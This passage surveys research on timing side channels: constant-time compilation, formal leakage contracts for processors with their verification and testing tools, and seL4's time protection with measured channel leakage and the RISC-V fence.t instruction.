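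Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes `__builtin_ct_select`, a new attempt to keep code constant-time through compilation. It did so at every optimization level in initial tests. It covers only the choice between two values, but support for arithmetic is planned. The proposal was still being tested on May 22, 2026, when one test failed, according to an automated message headed *[clang] [ConstantTime][Clang] Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection (PR #166703)* (2026).

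Programmers who don't want to change their code can turn off the compiler optimizations that introduce leaks. Geimer and Maurice turned off three optimizations in LLVM and three in GCC, which eliminated every leak the compilers had added to their constant-time test programs. With the LLVM settings, BearSSL ran 3.3% slower on average. Turning off the same optimizations may not prevent leaks in other programs or with future compilers.

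### Compilers with proofs about leakage

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. Like the C standard, such a proof ordinarily doesn't cover timing. To cover some of it, researchers add a leakage trace to a program's formal meaning, which lists the memory addresses the program accesses and the direction of each branch. A deterministic program is constant-time in this sense if any two runs with the same public inputs have the same leakage trace. A compiler preserves this property if it always turns constant-time source code into constant-time machine code, even if the trace changes.

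Gilles Barthe and colleagues extended CompCert's proof in this way, covering 17 of the compiler's 20 passes according to *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025). Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, has a compiler with a similar proof, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use it. Schneider and colleagues report that specialized compilers see little use because they support fewer processors and produce slower code than GCC and LLVM.

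The CompCert work assumed that a program's inputs fully determine its behavior. Conoly and colleagues dropped that assumption. Ordinary compiler correctness, called trace inclusion, is a form of refinement, so the refinement paradox applies to it too. For example, source code usually doesn't specify where in memory a temporary buffer goes. A compiled program could put the buffer at an address that depends on a key, so that its memory accesses reveal the key, and still satisfy trace inclusion.

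Suppose a program reads a username u, which it may leak, and a passphrase s, which it may not. Conoly and colleagues require that a single function f predict the leakage trace k of every run from the username alone:

k = f(u)

The same f must work for every passphrase. If we could pick a different f for each one, f could return the passphrase itself, and a program that leaked it would pass.

For a simple compiler pass, they prove that some function q converts the source program's leakage into the compiled program's. The compiled program then leaks q(f(u)), which still depends only on the username. This isn't enough if the compiler makes choices that the source left open. One of their solutions is to add a function, called an oracle, that supplies those choices, so the source program's meaning no longer leaves them open. They proved the result, for programs that finish, on a compiler that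 translates Bedrock2, a C-like language, into RISC-V machine code, and applied it to several cryptographic routines.

### CryptOpt: searching for speed and proving the result

CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues presented in 2023, searches for faster machine code for arithmetic routines like the multiplication used in elliptic-curve encryption. It makes random changes to the code, such as reordering two independent instructions or using a different instruction for the same operation. It times the variants on the actual processor and keeps changes that don't make the code slower. A verified checker then proves that the final code computes the same function as the original.

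The proof doesn't cover speed, which CryptOpt only measures, and a variant could be equivalent and still branch on a secret. CryptOpt avoids such variants by limiting its search to straight-line code, which has no branches. The memory addresses this code accesses don't depend on the numbers it multiplies. These limits rule out the leaks that Schneider and colleagues counted, but an instruction's duration could still depend on its inputs.

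### What these proofs say about time

None of these theorems limits the number of clock cycles a program takes. Conoly and colleagues describe constant time as a property of how data flows through a program, not of measured time. Their proof extends to machine code but not to the processor. *FreeSBee* (2026) comes closer to actual timing. It adds a pass to CompCert that removes secret-dependent differences in execution time, and checks the result on AES code with measurements and a timing analysis of the compiled program. But it mainly considers branches and, to some extent, caches.

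A processor can also undo the protection after the compiler has finished. UW PLSE's *Assembly transformations against side channels* describes computation simplification, in which a processor takes shortcuts in operations such as multiplying by 1 or subtracting 0, much as the toy division unit does when dividing. In Conoly and colleagues' model, an addition reveals nothing about the numbers it adds. That assumption would be false on a processor that shortened additions of 0.

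Intel and Arm processors have a setting that makes the timing of certain instructions independent of their data, but the manufacturer decides which optimizations it covers. Programmers can also avoid the trivial cases in their own code. For a 32-bit subtraction, UW PLSE fills the unused upper half of a 64-bit register with ones so that the number being subtracted is never 0. This takes seven instructions instead of one and works only against optimizations someone has anticipated. Drawing conclusions about timing from a compiler proof requires a matching guarantee about the processor, which leakage contracts try to provide.

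## Adding leakage to the processor's specification

A compiler proof about leakage has to assume what the processor reveals about each instruction, because the ISA doesn't specify it. A leakage contract is an ISA extended with a statement of what each instruction may reveal through side channels. Programmers keep secrets out of whatever the contract allows to leak, and chip designers make sure that the processor leaks nothing else.

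### From programming rules to contracts

Before there were contracts, cryptographers relied on informal rules. Billy Bob Brumley traces their history in *SoK* (2026), a survey of constant-time models.

Molnar and colleagues proposed an early rule, the program-counter model, around 2005. In this model, an attacker sees the program counter at every step, so a program is safe if its secrets don't affect which instructions run. Programs could still use a secret as an index into a table, which was reasonable for smart cards and other simple chips without caches, where every memory access takes the same time. Molnar and colleagues acknowledged that caches, variable-time instructions and speculation would break the model on other processors, and cache attacks on AES and RSA soon did. In the constant-time rule that replaced it, the attacker also sees the address of every memory access.

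In 2005 Intel contributed code to OpenSSL that relaxed the constant-time rule. The code let a secret determine which part of a cache line the program read, on the assumption that attackers could only find out which line it was. But accesses within a line can delay each other, and the CacheBleed attack used these delays to recover an RSA key. According to Brumley, attackers have eventually exploited every relaxation of the rule.

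The full rule also depends on knowing which instructions take variable time. On some older 32-bit Arm chips, a multiplication took between 2 and 5 cycles, depending on how many leading zero bytes an operand had. Many implementations of Kyber divided a secret number by a small public constant. Their developers expected the compiler to replace the division with faster instructions, but some compilers kept it, which made the timing attack KyberSlash possible.

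In 2021 Guarnieri and colleagues turned such rules into formal contracts, which a given processor either satisfies or violates.

### Atoms, traces and contract satisfaction

Reineke builds a contract from atoms, each of which describes one possible leak. An atom is a pair (π, ℓ). The condition π picks out the architectural states to which the atom applies, such as those where the next instruction is a division. The function ℓ gives the information that leaks in such a state, such as the value of the divisor. In a state σ, a contract C reveals the set

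C(σ) = {ℓ(σ) : (π, ℓ) is in C and π(σ) holds}.

If the ISA prescribes the run σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, the contract trace ctr(σ₀) is the sequence C(σ₀), C(σ₁), C(σ₂), ….

The attacker observes the real processor, which advances one clock cycle at a time. Let ATK(s) be what the attacker can observe in the microarchitectural state s, for example whether an instruction retires in that cycle. For a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the attacker trace atk(s₀) is the sequence ATK(s₀), ATK(s₁), ATK(s₂), ….

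A processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and s′ with the same microarchitectural part,

ctr(arch(s)) = ctr(arch(s′)) implies atk(s) = atk(s′).

If the caches and predictors start in the same state in two runs, the attacker can't distinguish the runs unless their contract traces differ. If the starting states differed, the timing could differ for reasons unrelated to the program's data.

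For the two-instruction processor with variable-time division, the contract needs only one atom, which reveals the divisor of every division, because neither the dividend nor the constants that a program loads affect the timing. The program `li R1, 6`, `li R2, 7`, `div R3, R1, R2` then has the contract trace ∅, ∅, {divisor = 7}.

A contract that reveals only the dividend doesn't capture all the timing leakage. Suppose a division runs twice with the dividend 0 in R1, but the divisor in R2 is 0 in one run and 42 in the other. Both runs have the same contract trace, containing only the dividend 0, but one division takes 1 cycle and the other takes 32.

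This chip's timing depends only on whether the divisor is one of the two special values, so its contract doesn't need to reveal the whole divisor. The table compares three contracts on three designs, for an attacker who sees when instructions retire. The second design is the one whose timing reveals the entire divisor.

| What the contract reveals about each division | 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, otherwise 32 | One cycle more than the divisor | Always 32 cycles |
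|---|---|---|---|
| The dividend | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| The divisor | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |

The last contract excludes the worst design, although the ISA permits it.

A contract that reveals less is better for programmers but leaves chip designers less freedom. Suppose a program adds 2 to a secret bit and divides by the sum, so the divisor is 2 or 3. The program is safe under the last contract, because neither value is 0 or 1. Under the contract that reveals the divisor, the programmer has to treat the program as leaky. It doesn't leak on the first design, but it would on the second, which also satisfies that contract.

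### How programmers and chip designers divide the work

Let p be a program together with its public data, and x its secret data. Write O_ISA(p, x) for the contract trace and O_chip(p, x) for what the attacker observes. Lau and colleagues define contractual noninterference as the following condition, for every p:

If O_ISA(p, x) = O_ISA(p, x′) for all secrets x and x′, then O_chip(p, x) = O_chip(p, x′) for all secrets x and x′.

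The programmer checks the "if" part, which requires no knowledge of caches or pipelines. The chip designer proves the implication once, for all programs. Together, the two results show that the program doesn't leak its secrets to that attacker on that chip.

This also gives a way to assign responsibility for Spectre. In the first variant, the victim's code never reads the secret byte when it runs as the ISA prescribes, so its contract trace is the same whatever the byte is. But the attacker can tell the values apart, so the processor violates the constant-time contract and the programmer is not at fault. A manufacturer could instead offer a weaker contract that also lists what instructions on mispredicted paths may reveal, which would make programmers and compilers responsible for preventing the leak.

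Different programs need different contracts. An encryption routine computes with secrets, so it needs the constant-time contract, which reveals control flow, memory addresses and the inputs to variable-time instructions. A browser that confines untrusted JavaScript can use a sandboxing contract, which also reveals every value the program loads. It therefore protects only data the program never loads when it runs as the ISA prescribes.

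### Proving that a design satisfies a contract

Checking a contract directly means comparing four runs, two of the ISA and two of the processor. Wang and colleagues showed that the two processor runs are enough if the processor is known to comply with its ISA. The instructions it retires then match the ISA's run, so a verifier can read the contract trace from them. Their tool, LeaVe, proved a contract for Sodor, a small teaching processor, in 98 minutes. A version that compared all four runs took 33.5 hours.

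LeaVe compares two copies of a processor whose contract traces match. It starts with a long list of guesses, such as that a given register always holds the same value in both copies. It searches for a case where all the guesses hold in one cycle but some fail in the next, discards those that fail, and repeats until no such case exists. If the remaining guesses imply that both copies retire instructions at the same times, the proof is complete. For each design, the table shows the least revealing contract that LeaVe could prove.

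| Processor | What the contract reveals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | Which instructions run | 7 minutes |
| DarkRISCV, three stages | Which instructions run | 11 minutes |
| Sodor, two stages | Also the outcome of each branch | 98 minutes |
| Ibex, default version | Also whether a divisor is 0 and whether memory accesses are aligned | 25 hours |
| Ibex with a one-line cache | As for the default version, but with full memory addresses | 23 hours |
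| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | As for the default version, plus the numbers multiplied | 22 hours |

The tool found an unusual leak in Sodor. When a branch's target is the next instruction, the same instructions run whether or not the branch is taken. But Sodor always predicts that a branch will not be taken and loses time when this is wrong, so the timing still reveals the outcome. A rule based only on which instructions run would miss this leak.

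These proofs assume that no interrupts or exceptions occur and that the processor is functionally correct. LeaVe also handles only processors that retire at most one instruction per cycle.

Processors that execute instructions out of order are much harder to verify. In *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried LeaVe on their own toy out-of-order core. LeaVe discarded all its candidate invariants and couldn't determine whether the core was secure. Their own method adds circuitry that reads the contract trace from the instructions the processor retires, without affecting how the processor runs. A commercial model checker then explores every possible program. This method proved the sandboxing contract in two and a half hours for a version of the core that delays memory accesses after a branch, while comparing four machines gave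 no answer within seven days.

Tan and colleagues also tested a defense that withholds a loaded value from later instructions until the load retires. With this defense, the core satisfies the sandboxing contract but violates the constant-time contract. The defense doesn't protect secrets that are already in a register before speculation begins, as may happen in an encryption routine. The model checker found the violation in less than a second, while proving sandboxing took 66 minutes for one version of the defense and 45 hours for another.

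On BOOM, an open-source out-of-order processor, the method found several attacks. In one, a load from a misaligned address raises an exception, but a later instruction has already used the loaded secret as an address. The method found this violation of the sandboxing contract in 120 minutes. With misaligned accesses excluded, it found an attack based on illegal memory accesses in 8.7 hours and, under the constant-time contract, one based on branch prediction in 1.4 hours. An earlier verification method had missed the attacks that use exceptions because its users had to specify the source of speculation in advance and had listed only branches.

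With those attacks excluded too, the search timed out after 24 hours without proving that BOOM is free of others. The search time grows exponentially with the number of instructions the processor can have in progress. The toy core allows four, while realistic processors usually allow more than 100. Reineke mentions a tool, VeloCT, that scales to BOOM, but it only identifies instructions that are safe to use with secrets. It excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that use only public data.

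### Testing processors whose designs are secret

Outside researchers can't prove that a commercial chip satisfies a contract because manufacturers don't publish the circuits, but they can look for violations. A tool called Revizor generates random programs and many inputs for each. It uses a simulator to find pairs of inputs that produce the same contract trace, then runs the program on the real chip with both inputs. If the running time or the cache contents differ, the chip violates the contract.

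According to Reineke, Revizor can automatically find Spectre and the family of attacks that includes Fallout. A later version found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Another team used the same approach to study exceptions. They began with a simple contract, extended it whenever the chip leaked something the contract didn't list, and found three vulnerabilities.

When a processor's design is open, a tester can also observe its internal state. Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, simulated two copies of a processor running the same program on different data. They recorded which internal registers differed between the copies in each cycle, and favored test programs that produced new or rare patterns of differences. Favoring these programs roughly doubled the number of patterns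 that 10,000 tests reached on a simple core called Rocket. On BOOM, wider coverage exposed violations sooner. Geier and colleagues had to leave out multiplication instructions, because their variable timing violated the contracts almost immediately and would have made the comparison trivial.

### Working out a contract from the chip

A tool can derive a contract from a processor's behavior instead of checking one that someone has written. Early tools needed the circuit design and a list of candidate atoms. If the chip had shortcuts for operands of 0 and 1, but the list contained only "the operand is 0", the tool could not describe the leak exactly.

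MALCOS needs neither the design nor the list. Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, describe how it builds a contract from test results:

1. It starts with an empty contract and uses Revizor, or a similar tool for Arm chips, to find a pair of runs that the chip distinguishes but the contract doesn't.
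2. It also collects pairs that look the same on the chip.
3. A solver searches for a new clause that separates the first kind of pair and as few as possible of the second.
4. When the tests find no more leaks, MALCOS removes clauses that the contract doesn't need.

Suppose a chip saves space by storing all registers that contain 0 in one place, and an attacker can detect this. Tests show that copying a 0 looks different from copying a 1, while copying a 1 looks the same as copying a 2. A clause that reveals every copied value would explain the first result, but it would also distinguish 1 from 2, which the tests do not. MALCOS therefore selects a narrower clause, which applies only when an instruction writes a 0 to a register.

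Moreno Sánchez and colleagues ran MALCOS on four Intel processors, with 260 million test executions taking about 20 hours on each processor. The contracts listed memory addresses, control flow, the counter that determines how often certain instructions repeat, and information about divisors. The same kinds of leak appeared on all four chips and matched independent measurements of which instructions vary in timing. For load and store instructions on two Arm cores, the Cortex-A72 and Cortex-A76, the tool produced six clauses in 5.5 and 21 hours. These clauses expose each address except its six lowest bits, which is exactly what an attacker learns from Flush+Reload with 64-byte cache lines.

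A contract derived this way covers only leaks that occurred during the tests. Another Arm core, the Cortex-A53, can reveal the position within a cache line as well. MALCOS detected no such leak on the two cores it tested, but that doesn't prove they lack it. The tool also does not cover code that runs with kernel privileges or leaks that depend on several instructions together.

### Granite: a proof from software down to the circuit

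Most of the proofs described so far assume that the processor is functionally correct and never receives an interrupt. Granite, a method Lau and colleagues published in July 2026, removes both assumptions. It produces one machine-checked proof that a processor computes the right results and that its cycle-by-cycle timing depends only on public information and what the contract lists.

The main difficulty is the refinement paradox, as in the case of the interrupt whose timing depends on a secret bit. Granite separates choices that must not depend on secrets from those that may. The simplest case is a circuit with a public input p and a secret input x. The proof must show that there are functions f and g such that, for all p and x,

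circuit(p, x) = (f(p), g(p, x)).

The first output is public and the second is secret. The specification doesn't say what f is, so the designer can choose the public output. But the same f has to work for every secret, as in Conoly and colleagues' compiler proof.

For a whole processor, three components play these roles:

- The driver makes the choices that must not depend on secrets, such as when the next instruction executes and when the processor takes an interrupt. It receives only public inputs and what the contract reveals.
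- The witness supplies values that may depend on secrets because other parts of the system must ignore them. An example is whatever is on a data wire while the signal next to it indicates that the data isn't valid.
- The leakage transformer, LT, calculates what the attacker sees from public inputs and the contract trace alone.

The processor is secure if there are a driver, a witness and a leakage transformer such that, after any number of cycles and for all public inputs p and secret inputs x,

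O_chip(p, x) = LT(p, O_ISA(p, x)),

where O_ISA is now the contract trace of the ISA run with that driver and witness. The processor's inputs and outputs must also match those the ISA prescribes. For the leaky interrupt, no suitable driver exists. It would have to order the interrupt at once if the secret bit is 1 and later if it is 0, but its inputs are the same in both cases.

Lau and colleagues construct the driver and the leakage transformer using a shadow copy of the processor that contains no secrets. Its data memory holds dummy values such as zeros. When an instruction reaches the execute stage, the shadow receives whatever the contract reveals about it, such as the direction of a branch or the address of a load. For a multiplication, the contract reveals only whether one of the operands is zero, so the shadow multiplies zeros if one is and nonzero dummy values otherwise. The proof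 shows that the shadow always has the same timing as the real processor.

This also covers speculation. The contract trace contains nothing about instructions on a mispredicted path, so if such an instruction made the timing depend on a secret, the shadow would fall out of sync and the proof would fail. Lau and colleagues therefore don't need to list known attacks.

They applied Granite to a four-stage processor with branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts and communication with external devices. The attacker can observe the control signals on the connection to those devices in every cycle. Adding the branch predictor to an earlier version took less than a day and required no change to the specification. However, the processor speculates much less than BOOM. It fetches and decodes instructions along a predicted path, but an instruction passes the execute stage only after all earlier ones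 have retired.

The proof exposed a gap in the contract. Lau and colleagues started with the usual constant-time list and couldn't finish the proof until they added writes to two registers that configure interrupts. One holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a program that wrote a secret there would reveal the secret through its control flow. Conoly and colleagues' proof about compiled code had missed this leak because nothing at the ISA level had made them consider it.

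Finally, Lau and colleagues connected the processor to a program. They compiled an existing C version of Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, with a standard RISC-V compiler and ran a checker on the machine code. The checker labels each register and byte of memory as secret or public, and rejects the program if a secret reaches a branch, an address or a variable-time instruction. They had proved that any program it accepts is constant-time, and it accepted Salsa20 in under a second.

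Combining this with the processor proof gives a single theorem that what the attacker observes is the same for every key and message. The compiler doesn't have to be correct, because the checker examines its output. The contract doesn't have to be right either, since it is only an intermediate step and doesn't appear in the final theorem. One still has to trust the proof assistant, the definition of what the attacker observes, the models of memory and the outside world, and a 200-line program that translates the verified circuit into a standard hardware language.

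The proof covers a processor that supports only a small selection of RISC-V instructions, runs a single hardware thread and can't modify its own program. Lau and colleagues haven't verified any real cache. They use a model of the memory system that they assume to be correct, in which response times may depend on addresses but not on the data stored there. The checker doesn't support interrupt handlers. The proof also excludes power use, timing within a clock cycle and attacks that require physical access. The team confirmed that standard tools can turn the design into a layout for a programmable chip, but they haven't tested it as part of a working system.

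### Missing contracts and wrong contracts

One objection is that a programmer writing for an ordinary laptop or phone has no contract to follow, since modern processors lack one, as Moreno Sánchez and colleagues note. The nearest equivalents are Arm's and Intel's settings for data-independent timing, and RISC-V's Zkt list. Intel's and RISC-V's versions still allow an instruction's timing to depend on addresses or on constants in the program. None of the three excludes timing differences due to speculation. Reineke considers it an open question how to express these promises as contracts.

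Tools like MALCOS partly answer the objection, since they can produce a contract without the manufacturer's help. Such a contract helps show what a chip leaks, but it gives programmers much less assurance than a manufacturer's promise would. The tests may have missed something, and the manufacturer's next model doesn't have to match their results.

A contract can also be wrong. The formal proof that the HACL\* library's source code is free of leaks depends on the assumption that multiplication takes constant time, which is false on some Arm and older x86 processors. Lau and colleagues use this example to illustrate the general problem that a security proof for software is only as good as its leakage model.

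A contract, unlike an informal rule, can be checked against the hardware. If the contract omits a leak that the attacker in the model could observe, a proof for the chip will fail, as happened with the interrupt registers. So far, this protection is available only for small open designs, and it depends on how the model defines the attacker. The attacker in LeaVe's model can observe when instructions retire but not how much power the chip uses. Bloem and colleagues have proved that Ibex satisfies a separate contract for power use, but they had to map each register in the circuit to the contract's model by hand.

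## Preventing timing channels in seL4 and proving it

Leakage contracts help programmers who want to stop their programs from leaking secrets. An operating system also has to confine programs that try to leak them, such as a malicious browser plugin or code that a Spectre attack has hijacked. Ge and colleagues argued that the operating system itself should therefore prevent timing leaks, just as it already keeps programs out of each other's memory. They called this time protection and built it into an experimental version of seL4.

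Time protection stops one security domain from affecting the timing that another observes. Caches, branch predictors and similar components retain state from earlier activity. For each one, the kernel must either give every domain its own part or reset the whole component to a fixed state before another domain runs.

### Dividing a cache by page coloring

The operating system decides which page of physical memory a program gets, and this determines all the address bits above those that give the position within the page. If the cache uses any of these higher bits to choose a line's set, the operating system controls which part of the cache each page can occupy. Pages that compete for the same part have the same color. A cache of size S with w ways (lines per set) and pages of size P has

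S / (w × P)

colors.

The x86 processor in the tests, an Intel Core i7-4700, has a 256 KiB second-level (L2) cache with eight ways. With 4 KiB pages, the cache has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colors, each covering 32 KiB. If the kernel gives one domain only pages of colors 0 to 3 and another only pages of colors 4 to 7, neither can evict the other's lines.

The same processor's first-level (L1) data cache has 32 KiB and eight ways, so it has 32 / (8 × 4) = 1 color. Any page can occupy any set, so the kernel can't partition this cache and has to flush it whenever it switches domains. The kernel also has to flush the TLB and the branch predictors, which are small and work with virtual addresses that it can't color.

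Flushing the larger caches as well would be slow. Emptying and refilling every cache takes up to 0.52 milliseconds on the x86 processor, compared with 0.027 milliseconds for the L1 caches alone. Flushing also wouldn't protect two domains that share a cache while running at the same time on different cores.

Coloring prevents domains from sharing any memory, even read-only libraries. This uses more memory but removes the shared cache lines that Flush+Reload depends on.

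### Separate kernels and fixed switching times

Programs with separate colors still call the same kernel. A system call loads kernel code into the cache, and a program in another domain can detect which cache lines the call used. Ge and colleagues therefore let each domain have its own copy of the kernel's code, stack and nearly all of the kernel's global data, stored in memory of that domain's colors.

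The first program to run after startup creates these copies. It sorts the free memory by color, clones a kernel into each domain's share and starts a program there. The kernel needs no information about how many domains there are or which colors they have. seL4 suits this design because it already stores most kernel objects in memory that user programs supply, so coloring that memory also separates the objects.

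When a time slice ends and a different domain is due to run, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It turns off the old domain's interrupts.
2. It switches to the new domain's kernel and turns on that domain's interrupts.
3. It flushes the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictors.
4. It reads the small amount of data that all the kernel copies still share, so that the time needed to access it later won't depend on the old domain.
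5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt, then starts the new domain.

Without the first two steps, a program could schedule a device interrupt to arrive during another domain's time slice. With 10-millisecond slices, the interruption would show up as a gap in the execution of the program in that domain.

The final wait, called padding, hides how long the flush took. Before the processor can empty a data cache, it must copy any modified lines back to memory. The more lines the old domain has modified, the longer this takes, so an unpadded flush creates a new timing channel. On the tested Arm processor, an i.MX 6, this channel carried 1.4 bits per switch. Ge and colleagues found no evidence of the channel after they set the total switching time to 58.8 microseconds on x86 and 62.5 on Arm.

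### Measuring a channel by mutual information

To test for leaks, a sender repeatedly picks a secret value s at random and tries to signal it, while a receiver measures a time t. The mutual information between s and t is the average number of bits that one measurement reveals about the secret:

M = Σₛ p(s) ∫ p(t|s) log₂( p(t|s) / p(t) ) dt

Here p(t|s) is the probability density of measuring t when the secret is s, and p(t) is the density over all secrets. If four secrets are equally likely and the receiver can always tell them apart, M is 2 bits. If the times are distributed identically for every secret, M is 0. Cock and colleagues had measured capacity, which is the highest mutual information a sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each signal. Ge and colleagues used equally frequent signals because the result is easier to estimate reliably. If M is exactly zero for these signals,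 the capacity is zero too.

An estimate of leakage from a limited number of measurements usually comes out above zero even without a leak. To measure this noise, Ge and colleagues shuffled the data, assigning each measured time to a random secret. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the secrets and the times but keeps the same values. They repeated this 100 times and calculated a limit, M₀, below which 95% of estimates would fall if there were no leak. An estimate above M₀ is evidence of a leak, though they treated anything below 1 millibit (a thousandth of a bit) as negligible even if it was above M₀. An estimate below M₀ means that the data contain no evidence of a leak, but a channel could still exist.

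### What time protection closed and what it left open

In one test, Ge and colleagues colored the programs' memory but let the programs share a kernel. The sender signaled one of four values by making one of three system calls or none, and the receiver counted misses in the cache sets that the kernel used. On x86, the channel carried an estimated 0.79 bits per 2-millisecond round, or about 395 bits per second. With separate kernels, the estimate fell to 0.6 millibits per round.

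They also tested each component separately. This table gives the estimates in millibits, with M₀ in parentheses:

| Component | x86, unprotected | x86, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
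| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

The estimate for branch targets on Arm rose, but it stayed below M₀, so it isn't evidence of a leak. But the measurement was so noisy that it could have missed a channel of several tens of millibits.

The clear failure is the x86 processor's L2 cache, where about 50 millibits remained despite coloring. Ge and colleagues attributed this to the prefetcher, which keeps a record of past accesses and uses it to load data a program will probably need soon. When they disabled the data prefetcher, the estimate fell to 6.4 millibits. This supports their explanation, though 6.4 was still above that test's M₀ of 4.1.

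They also repeated a known attack in which a program on one core recovers a GnuPG key from the cache activity of another core. With coloring, the attacker could no longer see any of the victim's activity.

### How much it slows a system down

Switching domains took 0.2 to 0.5 microseconds on x86 without protection and 30 microseconds with it, before padding. On Arm, it took 0.7 to 1.6 microseconds without protection and 27 to 31 with it. Flushing all the caches instead took 271 microseconds on x86 and 414 on Arm.

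A switch happens only at the end of a time slice, so with 10-millisecond slices, padding slowed the test programs by only up to about 0.7%. Some of them slowed down more from having less cache. On Arm, most programs ran less than 1% slower with half the cache, but one that works with a lot of data ran 6.5% slower. When that program shared the processor with an attacker that kept filling the cache, it ran 2% faster with full time protection than without, because the attacker could no longer evict its data. Passing messages between programs became about 15% slower on Arm and hardly changed on x86.

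### Why existing processors fell short

The x86 processor had no instruction for flushing only its L1 caches, so seL4 had to displace their contents by loading a buffer as large as the data cache and executing a chain of jumps as large as the instruction cache. Intel doesn't document which lines the processor evicts, so this method relies on guesses. It is also slow, because the processor mispredicts every jump in the chain. Intel had recently added support for flushing the L1 data cache, but this required an update to the processor's microcode (its internal control program) that wasn't yet available for the test machine.

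According to Sison, the x86 processor and both Arm processors that the group examined lacked instructions to clear many of the components inside a core, and some of those components couldn't be switched off either. None had a built-in way to wait until an exact time, so the kernel could do that only in software, by checking a clock repeatedly.

### The fence.t instruction

RISC-V allows anyone to add instructions. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added an instruction called `fence.t` to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core, and built three versions of it. The instruction clears the state inside the core and then waits until a set number of cycles after the timer interrupt.

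The basic version cleared the L1 caches, the TLBs and the branch predictors. A small channel remained because other components also affect timing. For example, CVA6 uses a pseudo-random number generator to choose which cache line to evict, and the generator's state depends on earlier cache misses.

For the extended version, the researchers searched the design for such components and cleared them too. This closed most channels, but one reappeared in some tests. The clear signal didn't reach every component in the same cycle, so information could move from a component that still held it into one that had already been cleared.

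The final version, called microreset, resets every flip-flop (a circuit element that stores one bit) in the core except those holding state that software relies on, such as the registers. It also writes modified cache lines back to memory and erases the caches' storage. The designers now have to identify only the state to keep, nearly all of which the ISA already describes, instead of every component that might leak.

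The table shows the results for a version of the L1 data cache that immediately copies every write to the next level, so it never holds modified lines:

| Method | Leak in millibits (M₀) | Cycles per switch |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,629 (0.5) | 1,243 |
| Existing instructions only | 1,165 (0.5) | 40,650 |
| `fence.t`, basic | 10.7 (1.6) | 4,073 |
| `fence.t`, extended | 248.4 (10.0) | 4,067 |
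| `fence.t`, microreset | 21.9 (27.8) | 4,125 |

Wistoff and colleagues tested microreset on five components with two cache designs. Only one of the ten estimates exceeded its M₀, by 0.1 millibits, which could easily happen by chance.

Padding was essential in the other cache design, which holds modified lines until it evicts them. Without padding, the duration of `fence.t` leaked almost 8 bits per switch, close to that test's maximum. Writing back a full cache of modified lines took about 18,600 cycles, so the researchers padded the total to 22,000. On a 1 GHz processor that switches domains 1,000 times a second, this takes about 2.1% of the running time, compared with about 0.3% for the design in the table. The changes enlarge the core by less than half a percent.

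CVA6 executes instructions in order. Wistoff and colleagues expected that separating the state to keep from the state to clear would be harder in out-of-order processors, but still feasible.

### Proving time protection without modeling time

Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, proposed a way to prove that timing doesn't leak without knowing how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers don't specify. Let h be the part of the hardware's state that can affect the running domain's speed. The domain's next step takes time f(h), where f is an unknown function. If no other domain can influence h, then none can influence f(h), whatever f is.

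The argument has three cases. The time an ordinary instruction takes depends only on cache lines of the domain's own colors and on components that the kernel flushed before the domain started. The time a system call takes depends on the same things, since the domain has its own kernel. Padding makes the total time of a switch to another domain constant. The proof therefore has to show only that the kernel divides the cache, flushes the other components and pads switches correctly, which doesn't require calculating how long anything takes.

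Turning this into a formal proof was harder than expected. The state of a cache depends on the order of memory accesses, which compilers and processors can change. The 2013 confidentiality proof dealt with the refinement paradox by removing every visible choice from the specification, but nobody can do this for choices the hardware makes in undocumented ways.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) solves this by ignoring the order of accesses. Its model records only the set of touched addresses, TA, which contains every address the kernel might access on behalf of a domain. The set can safely include extra addresses, such as a whole table when the kernel reads only one entry. If TA contains addresses 1 and 2, the proof covers reading 1 and then writing 2, the reverse, and every other sequence of accesses to the two. The proof requires only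 that the hardware's choice of sequence not depend on anything hidden from the running domain.

Let phys(a) be the physical address to which a refers, and let P be the memory that belongs to the running domain. The central condition is

phys(a) ∈ P for every a in TA.

Buckley and colleagues proved that confidentiality extends to caches and time for any kernel that meets three conditions:

- Its steps satisfy the condition on TA.
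- Its domain switches flush and pad correctly.
- It already has a confidentiality property like seL4's, strengthened so that secrets of other domains can't affect TA.

The theorem shows that the hardware state an attacker could observe contains no secrets from other domains, so no measurement of that state can reveal them. It doesn't describe how an attacker measures anything.

The theorem also depends on a hardware contract, which requires that the processor can reset all the state inside the core and wait until a set time. The contract allows the time to access a cache outside the core to depend only on addresses that compete for the same space. The worst-case duration of a switch must also be known, or the padding might be too short. Unlike a leakage contract, this contract doesn't list what individual instructions reveal.

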